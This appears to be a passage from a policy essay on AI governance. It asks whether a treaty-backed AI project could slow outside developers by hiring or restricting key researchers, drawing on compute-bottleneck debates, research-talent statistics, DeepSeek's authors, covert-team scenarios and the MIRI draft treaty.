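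Better evidence would have to come from experiments on research. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much they discover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes a cheaper method, asking managers at AI companies how much faster their companies would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### What researchers expect

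*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about an extreme change in research labour. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that labour grew 900-fold while compute for experiments and training grew as usual. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run, and the estimates for overall progress ranged from about 2 to 20 times as fast.

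The interviews are much better evidence about adding labour than about removing it, because losing researchers can slow progress a lot even when adding them speeds it up only a little. If a single Cobb-Douglas exponent held over the whole range, the researchers' answers would put labour's exponent between 0.10 and 0.44, and losing 80% of the labour would leave progress at 49% to 85% of its former speed. But with ρ = −0.5, multiplying labour by 900 makes progress only 3.7 times as fast, well within the researchers' range, and removing 80% of the labour cuts progress to 38% of its former speed.

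The five disagreed about how much research taste matters. Two said the experimental part of a project would go at most 15% faster if the copies spent more time designing the best experiments, and two others said it would go at least twice as fast. One argued that many people are already good at choosing experiments and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone can get. Another thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, so people who could reliably pick those would be very hard to replace. The interviews took place in March 2024, when people still did nearly all of the research.

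### A company without the best researchers

Forethought has also published the best-known attempt to turn the compute bottleneck into numbers. In a CES function with equal shares and ρ below zero, even unlimited labour can speed up progress only so much. The ceiling is 4 times at ρ = −0.5, and about 30 times at the ρ = −0.2 that Tom Davidson considers in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

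Greenblatt objected that a low ρ is hard to reconcile with the history of AI. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, compute for experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude and labour by three or four. If the two were strong complements, the shortage of labour would have made extra compute nearly worthless, yet companies kept buying more of both. Davidson found this fairly convincing against a formula that uses raw compute, and moved further towards a ρ above −0.2. At exactly −0.2, losing 80% of the labour cuts progress to 42% of its previous rate with full compute, and to 50% of its previous rate if compute was already at a tenth of that level. The choice between complements and Cobb-Douglas would then make little difference to the value of hiring.

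Davidson thought the objection weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed much less since 2012. Greenblatt's other argument applies to that version too. Greenblatt guesses that a company with all of OpenAI's resources would progress perhaps ten times more slowly if its staff thought ten times more slowly and its best researcher were only about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better researchers stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff. A company whose staff were ten times faster than OpenAI's, and all as good as its best, should therefore progress perhaps ten times as fast as OpenAI.

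Davidson replied that if near-frontier experiments and labour are strong complements, the slow company would have more compute than it could use. Its researchers would never ask for more chips, whereas researchers at real companies ask all the time. Real companies could therefore be near the point where compute starts to limit them, whether or not by coincidence. But Davidson doubted that the slow researchers would have no use for more compute, because they could search automatically through many designs or run every experiment at full scale. Evolution, for example, produced intelligence with almost no thought and a great deal of trial and error. Davidson called the thought experiment probably the strongest argument against this version of the bottleneck, though not a devastating one.

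The two agree that a company with plenty of compute would lose a great deal if it had only worse researchers, which is the more important point for the hiring argument. They disagree about how much it would gain from better ones. It is less clear how much of the tenfold slowdown comes from researcher quality. With a labour exponent of 0.5, thinking ten times more slowly accounts for a factor of 3.2, which leaves another factor of 3.2 for the missing ability.

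In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a "SlowCorp" with the same total compute as a normal company but 800 employees instead of 4,000, nobody better than the median, and one week to do a year's work. They guess that it would make at most about a tenth of the normal company's progress. They assume that losing four fifths of an interchangeable workforce would still leave about a third of its useful output, because the remaining people would get in each other's way less. Easier coordination does not replace the skill lost when the best people leave.

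A commenter on the forum version of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* suggested that if compute had grown as it did but nobody had been allowed to run an experiment larger than AlexNet, the extra compute might well have stopped helping. A treaty that capped training runs would put outside developers in a similar position, though with a much higher limit.

### What small experiments have been enough for

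Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations shows how much compute useful ideas have taken to develop. Barnett started with three generations of Llama and with DeepSeek-V2 and V3, whose developers had described their training in detail. The catalogue includes the pretraining methods used in those models, whether or not the methods were famous. The compute totals cover every model trained for each original paper, including those for ablation experiments. Some of the papers' authors supplied missing figures.

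The table gives examples, with the time the same experiments would take on eight H100 chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed.

| Innovation | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1.5 hours |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours |
| Rotary position embeddings | 9.6 × 10^19 | 8 hours |
| SwiGLU | 5.6 × 10^20 | 2 days |
| Grouped-query attention, which saves memory | 1.9 × 10^21 | 1 week |
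| Chinchilla scaling laws | 1.05 × 10^23 | 1 year |
| Multi-head latent attention (MLA) | 1.56 × 10^23 | 18 months |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words ahead | 3.85 × 10^23 | nearly 4 years |

Either cap mentioned earlier, GPT-2's training compute or eight H100s, would still have allowed about half of the 36. Nine needed almost no training compute, mostly because they do the same calculation more efficiently and so don't require a full training run to check. Multi-token prediction used the most compute, but still less than 10^24 FLOP, so the limit on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not have prevented any of the published experiments.

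The two caps would block different innovations. Of the nine that clearly used more hardware than eight H100s, seven are ways to split training across many chips, which a developer with only eight would have little use for. But Barnett has no hardware figures for 13 of the 36 innovations, and ten of those took more than 10^22 FLOP, so eight chips would probably allow fewer than half of the 36 unless researchers were willing to wait months for results. The innovations that needed little compute also tend to be older. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP (excluding those that need almost none) and a cluster of about 1,000 H100s.

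Some important innovations took little compute to develop. Seven of the innovations came from universities, and six of those took less than 10^21 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer accounts for most of the efficiency gain up to 2023, and it was among the innovations on the list that took the least compute. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If so, outside developers would still have plenty of useful experiments to run, and taking their researchers would slow them more than the bottleneck argument suggests. But the catalogue covers only pretraining, and the original papers don't include the earlier research each idea built on or the larger tests that persuaded companies to adopt it.

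In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that those larger tests are essential. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago added three improvements that work at any scale (layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention) to a model of 165 million parameters, and together they made training about 3.5 times as efficient. The team estimates that the largest advances, which depend on scale, improve efficiency by 10 to 50 times or more and account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. Small tests would have missed multi-query attention, for example. Its inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so its value became clear only as models grew.

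The Transformer fits this argument less well. Josephson counts it as dependent on scale, but its inventors could see that it was better from experiments that eight modern chips could repeat in an afternoon. Gundlach and colleagues also measured an advantage over older networks even in tiny models. Researchers needed larger models to learn how large the advantage would become. The Kaplan rule is a better example for Josephson because its small-scale tests were misleading.

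Davidson replies to Josephson that good researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Davidson notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though very few experiments are now as large as a frontier training run. Josephson responds that a "small" experiment at a leading company uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers can get. With that much compute, a company can see whether an idea is starting to work at scale. A group limited to eight chips would have to guess more often, and the people best at guessing would be among the first the project tried to hire.

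## The researchers who would remain outside

If the project hired the people who are best at choosing experiments, outside developers would have to rely on everyone else. That group could be very large, since hundreds of thousands of people have published AI research or released AI software, and the project would probably employ a few thousand researchers at most. But most people in that group have never tried to make training more efficient, and nobody keeps a list of those who have.

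### How many people work on AI

Most of the recent figures come from Stanford HAI's yearly collection of statistics, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The Hoover Institution (2026), a research institute at Stanford, counted the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers. *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021) gives the number of people who submitted papers in 2019 to NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference.

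| Group | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | about 25,000 | A forum commenter's guess at total staff, including expected hiring |
| DeepSeek, up to April 2026 | 356 | Authors of its seven main papers |
| NeurIPS, 2019 | 15,920 | People who submitted a paper |
| NeurIPS, 2025 | 26,380 | People who attended, in person or online |
| Computing staff at universities in the United States and Canada, 2024–25 | 6,683 | Professors, lecturers and postdoctoral researchers in every branch of computing |
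| New AI doctorates in the United States and Canada, 2024 | 442 | Graduates who took jobs in companies, universities or government |
| AI authors and inventors in 21 countries, not including China, 2025 | about 523,000 | People with research, data or models to their name on any AI subject |
| GitHub, a site for sharing software, 2025 | 206,880 | AI projects that at least ten users have starred |

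Adding up these numbers would count many people several times. A doctoral student at Tsinghua University who works for DeepSeek, attends NeurIPS and runs a popular project on GitHub would be in three rows. The overlap is especially large in China. In an earlier count by the Hoover Institution, 171 of the 201 DeepSeek researchers with a known background were affiliated with a Chinese university or related research institution at the time.

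Of the 523,000 authors and inventors, about 220,000 are in the United States, 50,000 in India and 49,000 in Germany. This total is the largest of the figures but the least useful, because medicine, image processing and software engineering are among the group's most common specialities, and a large part of it has probably never trained a language model. The figure for the three companies has the same problem, and the companies don't say how many of their staff do research.

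NeurIPS authors are probably the closest match to the group that matters. The conference received 21,575 papers in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2019. If the number of people per paper stayed the same, about 52,000 people submitted one. The earlier example of hiring 100 researchers assumed that 10,000 people work on AI methods, or about a fifth of those who submitted. That seems plausible, but it's only a guess.

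Independent contributors are the hardest to count. Jianlin Su's blog and the contest that made Muon known show that they can matter, but most AI projects on GitHub use existing models and don't improve training methods. These contributors are also spread across many countries. American projects made up nearly 80% of GitHub AI projects with at least ten stars in 2011 and 32% in 2025. China's share was 11%, which is probably too low because many Chinese programmers use domestic sites. A project that wanted to hire independent contributors would struggle to identify them before they had published something important.

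### What universities still do

Universities used to build most of the leading AI models. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that companies' share of the largest models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. By 2021 the average company model was 29 times larger than the average university model. About 70% of new AI doctorates went to companies in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

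The share of models has hardly changed since. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies built 87 on their own, universities built one, and companies and universities built five together. The joint projects explain how Tsinghua University could contribute to four notable models, as many as DeepSeek.

Counts of papers give almost the opposite picture. Universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11%. Among each year's 100 most cited papers, the number from companies fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Companies are probably publishing less of their best work, so these figures overstate universities' share of the world's progress, just as the count of models understates it.

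Universities have also been hiring more new AI PhDs. In the United States and Canada, they hired 79 in 2022 and 145 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Companies hired 280 and then 288, so nearly all of the growth was at universities. Companies were offering some researchers record pay during this period, which suggests that high salaries at the top don't automatically empty universities. But some of the 145 might have taken company jobs if they had been offered them.

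Academics have far less computing power than companies. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues tested in 2024 what researchers could do with a typical university's chips, and found that a group with four chips could train a model of one billion parameters in 18 days. The model's original developers had used 64 chips for three days. One billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and a group that needs 18 days for each run can't try many ideas.

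Academics have already worked for years under something like a compute cap, so a strict agreement would take much less from them than from an OpenAI engineer who is used to thousands of chips. Universities have also produced many of the methods that a developer with few chips would want most. Four are in the earlier table of widely used methods, and two more appeared in 2023. QLoRA, from the University of Washington, reduced the memory needed to adapt a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48, which fits on a single chip. PagedAttention, from a group led from Berkeley, manages memory better and lets the same chips serve two to four times as many requests.

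Neither method directly reduces the compute needed to train a model from scratch, which is what a treaty would measure. But they reduce the computing resources needed to modify and run models that somebody else has already trained. If powerful open-weight models were available, outside developers could benefit a lot from methods like these without exceeding a limit on training.

Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, has gone further than most universities could. Its Olmo 3.1 Think model has 32 billion parameters, compared with an estimated 3 trillion for xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI calls their results comparable on several benchmarks and credits careful selection of data. "Comparable" overstates Olmo's results on one of those benchmarks, a school mathematics competition, where the chart shows about 78% for Olmo 3 and 93% for Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that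 Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Part of that saving came from distillation, training on the outputs of a stronger model, which Ai2 might not be able to do if the strongest models were all inside a secret project.

### Whether a project or a ban would empty the universities

Money alone would not stop a project from hiring most academics. Anson Ho estimates that most researchers at a frontier company earn about $1 million a year. Paying that to all 6,683 people in the table would cost $6.7 billion a year, while American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. A government that was serious about slowing outside progress could afford to hire every computing professor in North America, including those who don't work on AI.

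Hiring the professors too would be strange, because they also teach the engineers whom the project and the rest of the economy will need in five years. They might also be hard to recruit, since some have presumably turned down large salaries already and others have tenure and families nearby. A project would more likely hire a few hundred, mostly those who work on large models, and leave the rest.

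The loss could still be serious for doctoral students, as it was in Germany after 1933. The number of new doctorates is also small enough for a few departures to matter. If the 442 doctoral graduates of 2024 had been spread evenly over 50 universities, each university would have produced about nine, and losing one or two supervisors could have reduced that number considerably.

A research ban would affect more academics than hiring would. Under a compute limit alone, such as the 10^27 FLOP threshold in "Intelsat for AGI", universities could carry on, because none comes near it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well. Academics would be fairly easy to police under such a rule, because their careers depend on published papers. If journals and conferences refused work on more efficient training, most doctoral students would choose another subject, even if nobody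 inspected their laboratories. Many could move into medicine or robotics.

However, someone who had stopped working on training methods would still know how to do that work. Universities outside the agreement would also be free to continue it, and their papers would be available to everyone.

### Where Chinese researchers trained and where they work

China has the largest group of researchers whom an American-led project might fail to hire. For a long time, most of its best researchers left the country. MacroPolo (2019), a former think tank of the Paulson Institute, studied 2,800 Chinese researchers who had published at NeurIPS over the previous decade. About three-quarters worked outside China, and 85% of those were in the United States.

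MacroPolo tracked "top-tier" researchers, defined as people with a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a conference that accepts about one submission in five. In 2019, nearly 60% of these researchers worked in the United States, and 29% had a first degree from China. MIT Technology Review (2024) reported that by 2022 the share working in the United States had fallen to about two-fifths. By then, 47% had a first degree from China, and 28% worked there.

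The most successful authors were still more concentrated in the United States. According to China Banking News, 65% of the top 0.5% were there in 2019, with 10% in Canada and 8% in France. The tracker's 2022 figures cover a wider group, the top 2%, with 57% in the United States and 12% in China.

The tracker misses researchers who don't publish. That probably makes the American share too low, since OpenAI and Anthropic publish little of their work, and a tracker for 2026 would miss even more of their staff. The existing tracker also counts papers on every machine-learning subject, including many unrelated to reducing the compute that language models need.

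Chinese researchers who moved to the United States have mostly stayed. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*, a summary of work by a Georgetown University research centre, reports that through 2018, nine out of ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States remained for at least five years. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed 100 Chinese researchers who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and worked at American institutions. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that by 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. Sheehan called it "honestly quite surprising" how well the United States had done.

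However, Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and most of the recent drop came in a single year. The data leave out researchers in China, so the trend for Chinese researchers could be different. But more good jobs at home and stricter American visa rules make the next generation more likely to stay in China.

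### Who works at DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best available source on that generation because it still lists authors on its papers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) covers the 223 people who wrote the company's first five papers. Over half had never had an affiliation outside China. Only 24% had any tie to the United States, and 63% of those had spent just one year there.

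The Hoover Institution's 2026 update covers seven papers, up to DeepSeek V4 in April 2026, and their 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations are known, 145 (53.5%) have spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. The median author had 681 citations, up from 249 a year earlier, but part of the increase came from other researchers citing DeepSeek's own papers during 2025.

The company also has a core of 31 people who are authors on all seven papers. Only ten of them have spent their entire careers in China, a smaller share than among all authors. Unless many of the other 21 have no recorded history, this suggests that experience abroad is more common in the core than among the rest. The 80 authors who have had an American affiliation are the most cited group, with an average of 4,108 citations, and most of them now work in China. So "mostly home-trained" fits DeepSeek's workforce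 as a whole, but it fits the people who may matter most somewhat less well.

Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87% of Chinese researchers stayed in the United States, while the Hoover study found that 70% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors had ended up in China. The results differ because Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who already had jobs in the United States, and the Hoover study started with people who had written papers for a company in Hangzhou, who tend to live in China. Neither figure is the chance that a typical Chinese researcher will go home.

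In *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, Frazier (2025) uses the earlier Hoover study to make an argument similar to the one for hiring. About 200 researchers led DeepSeek's progress, and about 50 of them had spent time at American institutions, so Frazier concludes that the United States could have delayed the company by making it harder for those 50 to return, but says this isn't an endorsement of doing so. If the 50 were among the best, this might have worked for a while. But DeepSeek added more than 130 authors in the following year, and most of its researchers had never lived abroad, so it would have had plenty of people to promote. We don't know how good they would have been without the 50 to learn from.

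DeepSeek's team is small enough that a project's recruiter could, in principle, write to all 31 core members in an afternoon. The worry for the project is that a few hundred people, most of whom had never worked for an American company, were enough to come close to the frontier.

### What they have produced

After multi-head latent attention and GRPO, DeepSeek developed "sparse attention", which it used in V3.2 in December 2025. The model compares each word with only some of the earlier words, so long texts take much less computing. DeepSeek released V4 as an open-weight model in April 2026. It says V4 rivals the leading closed American models on major benchmarks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

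Moonshot made Muon work at a much larger scale. Its Kimi K2 model of July 2025 has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). Large runs with Muon had tended to become unstable, so Moonshot's engineers added a step that limits how large certain internal values can grow. They then trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, that run used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is three times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and far below the one in "Intelsat for AGI".

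Alibaba released even more notable models, with 11 in 2025, behind only OpenAI with 19 and Google with 12. KrASIA reports that a member of Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the top papers at NeurIPS that year. The paper adds a simple gate after the attention step, which lets the model scale down attention results that aren't useful. The researchers compared over 30 variants, some with 15 billion parameters, on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The idea is simple enough for a student to have had, but no university group could have tested it so thoroughly.

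China produced 30 notable models in 2025 and the United States produced 50. (The web summary, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, gives 35 and 59, which is nearly the same ratio.) Chinese institutions contributed to 41 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021, while the number with American contributions fell from 64 to 46. A paper with authors in both countries counts once for each.

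There is a good case that the most important work is still American. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer. American companies also pay more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI concludes that the companies with the most compute probably also have the best researchers, and doubts that companies with a tenth of the compute can make up the difference through better ideas.

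We can't tell from this evidence how much is due to the researchers and how much to their chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of the leading Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. If Chinese researchers had had that budget, they might have made some of the same discoveries. Researchers at American companies are also often not American. According to *Wired*, six of the eight people who wrote the Transformer paper were born outside the United States.

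Who makes a breakthrough first also matters less for keeping a compute limit meaningful, because outside developers who wanted to get past the limit would need to reach a known capability with less compute. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and several companies followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a very speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1. Chinese companies have had years of practice at using less compute because they have had fewer chips. But they had public information about o1 to work from, and Anthropic has accused three of them of training on its models' outputs, so R1 may not show what they could do without access to frontier research and models.

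### A project of the United States and its allies

Which countries join the agreement determines whether these people are potential recruits or competitors. The MacroPolo figures for 2022 allow a rough estimate. That year, 42% of top-tier researchers worked in the United States, 28% in China and 30% elsewhere. Suppose that two-thirds of that last group live in countries that would join, such as Britain, Canada, Germany and South Korea, and that the project hires three-quarters of the people it could hire, as in the first section's illustration.

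A project of the United States and its allies could then recruit from 62% of top-tier researchers and would get about 47%. Among the top 2%, it would get about 58%, because a larger share of them work in the United States.

Background checks could make these numbers much smaller. KrASIA cites a Paulson Institute figure that 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) warns that a secret government project might be unable to complete checks on a large fraction of the people it wanted. If the project turned away that 38%, its share of top-tier researchers would fall to about 35%. It probably wouldn't be so strict. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that only the small groups working directly with the most advanced models need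 the tightest security, so others could work in less sensitive jobs.

Rejecting researchers could also speed up progress outside the project. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his US security clearance in 1950 and moved to China in 1955, where he led the country's missile programme. If half of the Chinese-trained top-tier researchers in the United States went to China, the number there would grow by nearly 30%. Assuming equal exponents, as in the last section, and no additional chips, progress in China would be about 13% faster.

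A more basic problem is that the project could employ half of the world's best researchers without reducing China's research labour. The strongest developers outside the project would be DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and ByteDance, and it would have hired hardly any of their staff. Chinese companies would lose the papers and open models that Americans now publish, but mostly because of secrecy. The hiring would mainly slow down universities and companies in member countries, which governments could already regulate directly.

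Countries that belong to neither side might also compete for the same people. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a joint project of "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power but too little of either to reach the frontier alone. It reports that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from or currently work in countries other than the United States and China, and suggests that such a project could "call home" many of them.

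The 87 researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China, so someone born in France who has spent 20 years at an American company counts. People often misread the number as meaning that all 87 work outside those two countries. The list comes from Google Scholar profiles that researchers had labelled "machine learning" in October 2025, so it leaves out anyone without such a profile and favours people who have been publishing for a long time. It does show that most of the best-known researchers have a second country they might move to. This helps an American project if those countries join it, and hurts it if they build a rival.

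Any such rival would have many good researchers and few chips. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. These shares are rough, because the clusters in their chart total only about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, while Stanford HAI estimates a world total of 17.1 million. Researchers seem to be spread much more evenly than chips.

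### A project that includes China

If China joined in good faith, the project could recruit from about 90% of top-tier researchers and would hire about two-thirds of them on the same assumptions. The share of the top 2% would be nearly the same. No large group of experienced researchers would remain under one government or company outside the agreement. The outsiders would be people who refused to join, people the project didn't want, and researchers in non-member countries, perhaps India or Israel.

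The argument for hiring is strongest with this membership. Under the equal-exponent formula, losing two-thirds of their effective research labour would slow outside developers to about 57% of their former speed. It might slow them more, because the people left behind would be scattered. The 31 people in DeepSeek's core team, for example, have worked together on seven papers and would get less done if they were spread over 20 countries. Vetting would also exclude fewer people, since a joint project could not easily reject applicants for having studied in Beijing.

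Hiring three-quarters of the researchers in both countries would be difficult, though. Many Chinese engineers wouldn't want to move abroad, and their government might not let them. The project would probably need laboratories in both China and the United States, which would make it harder to keep secrets and harder for each side to be sure what the other was doing. "Intelsat for AGI" gives the United States a majority of votes, which might not appeal to China, since it has several of the world's best AI companies. And if China joined but most of its researchers stayed in their present jobs, the project wouldn't much reduce the amount of research labour outside it.

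### A project that China joins while keeping a covert effort

China might also sign the agreement, send researchers to the project and secretly keep a team at home. The United States or any other member might do the same, but the numbers here are for China. Such a team wouldn't need to be large. A team the size of DeepSeek's author list would have about 350 people.

NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, which implies roughly 12,700 authors at the 2019 ratio of people to papers. If 28% of them worked in China, that is about 3,600 people. Holding back 350 of them would reduce the number available to the project by a tenth. The project's share of the world's top-tier researchers would fall from about 67% to 65%, and inspectors would not notice the difference from the totals.

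The argument for hiring nearly fails in this case, even though the project would include almost as large a share of researchers as in the previous case. The government would know who was good when it chose the covert team, and would probably include people with experience of training large models. One headhunter estimated that only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining. If that is right, keeping back even 20 or 30 of them would probably be enough to run a serious programme. Colleagues inside the project might also send ideas to the covert team.

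Hiring could still help in two ways. First, the covert team would have to work without the many other researchers, suppliers and students who now support China's companies, and it would have few chips if inspectors had found most of the country's clusters. Second, people would notice if the best-known researchers disappeared. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were building a bomb, and wrote to warn Stalin. If some of DeepSeek's core authors neither joined the project nor published anything for a year, other governments would have reason to ask where they were.

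That signal depends on most researchers publishing or having a known job. If the leading companies had all stopped publishing, a missing author would no longer stand out, and inspectors would need a register of who worked where. The register could cover the few hundred people in each country who have worked on the largest training runs, but not the thousands of students who might replace them. A government with several years to prepare could train a covert team of people who had never published a paper.

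## Whether a project could keep the people and their ideas

A register would show inspectors where researchers worked, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to join the project or stop people who left from using what they had learned there. Keeping ideas inside the project would be harder than keeping people, because employees can reveal an idea without resigning, and sometimes without meaning to.

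### Persuading researchers to join

The project could match company pay. Under a strict compute limit, it would also be the only place in the world where a researcher could test an idea at full scale. People who had spent their careers on very large models would have to join it or work on something else.

Security checks would slow recruitment. Nearly half of top-tier researchers earned their first degree in China, and the United States normally gives clearances only to its own citizens. Foreigners can get, at most, limited access to particular secrets. Even for Americans, a Top Secret clearance has recently taken most of a year. If the project began hiring on the day a treaty came into force, many recruits would still be waiting for clearance months later, and the project would have to pay them in the meantime or let them work for someone else.

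An international project could be more flexible about whom it takes on, as the Manhattan Project was. It built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War and relied on refugee physicists from countries America was fighting. It also took on Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union even though the British had vetted him.

Some researchers would refuse to join. In September 2026, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic left the industry and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build AI that can improve itself, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). A month later Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to former students and everyone else who had learned from Bengio's work. Bengio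 writes that motivated reasoning led him to play down colleagues' warnings for years, and that ChatGPT made the contradiction too great to ignore.

The letter is evidence for both sides. Some people do give up well-paid work that they think is dangerous, but Bengio's story suggests that most find reasons to carry on. Good pay and the world's best computers would be reasons to stay in the project.

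The effect of a refusal depends on what the person does next. Someone who leaves AI, or moves to safety research that doesn't make training cheaper, no longer helps outside developers, just as if the project had hired them. The refusals that would undermine the slowdown would come from people who object to the project but like the work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Most of the signatories kept working on technology at Google. Under a treaty, people like them might go to a university or a foreign company and keep improving training methods.

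Researchers who did join could also leave. California's courts don't enforce non-compete clauses, so the ones Hausenloy and colleagues want for MAGIC would probably need a new law. If 5% of the staff left each year, more than a fifth of the original team would have left after five years, and each would know some of the project's methods.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The fullest plan for dealing with researchers comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades. MIRI doesn't want a project. Its draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would stop frontier development everywhere, possibly for decades, so thousands of developers would need other work.

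Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. They counted the 2,708 contributors that six companies had each named for a recent model, and allowed for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish no such lists. They think that a much smaller group, in the hundreds, is critical. They base this on an interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, estimated that fewer than 150 people were worth trusting with a huge computing budget.

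These figures cover people who can build a frontier model with thousands of chips. A different, probably larger group could find a way to train a small model with less compute. Scher and colleagues accept that work on a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, and that inspectors could miss it.

In an essay about countries that refuse to sign, MIRI argues that if even a few of these researchers moved to such a country, its AI programme would gain far out of proportion to their number. Having so few researchers therefore makes them easier to track but each escape more serious. A government that kept track of 95% of 300 critical people would lose track of 15, enough for a good research group.

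The draft treaty covers both AI research and the people who do it. It restricts research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, spreading training over many sites to avoid inspection, and improving AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Member states could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research, and the same prohibitions would apply to their citizens and companies abroad. An engineer who took a job doing banned research in a non-member state would risk arrest.

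To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their jobs, and place auditors in some organisations that used to do AI research. Whistleblowers could claim asylum, and no confidentiality agreement could stop them from reporting a violation. MIRI also wants the member states to fund placements in safer research for former developers, which would give them an income and mean that a rogue state would have to pay more to hire them.

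The placements would be affordable, at about $5 billion a year for 5,000 people on frontier-company pay. The rules on speech would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite the American doctrine of "deemed exports", under which explaining a controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it. At an AI company where half the researchers are foreign, an ordinary team meeting could require a licence.

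They also cite the American rules that treated encryption as a weapon until 1996, but those rules were much better at restricting products than knowledge. Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which anyone could carry through customs. A new training method can usually be described in less text than PGP's source code, so it would probably be even harder to contain.

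### Two programmes for weapons scientists

Scher and colleagues name two precedents for paying scientists to keep them from doing harmful work. Operation Paperclip brought former enemies to work for the United States, and the International Science and Technology Center paid Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work at home.

Under Operation Paperclip, the United States hired about 1,600 German and Austrian specialists between 1945 and 1959, partly to keep them from the Soviet Union. The recruitment was very successful. Wernher von Braun's team built the Redstone missile, a version of which launched the first American satellite, and later built the Saturn V moon rocket.

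The United States hired most of the best German rocket specialists, but this was much less successful at holding back the Soviet Union. In October 1946, Soviet troops moved more than 2,000 German specialists to the USSR in a single operation. One was Helmut Gröttrup, who had worked on guidance for von Braun's V-2 rocket. Soviet engineers flew a copy of the V-2 in 1948 and sent Gröttrup's group home in the early 1950s. Drawing on the work of these Germans, some captured hardware and good engineers of its own, the Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit in 1957, about four months before the United States did.

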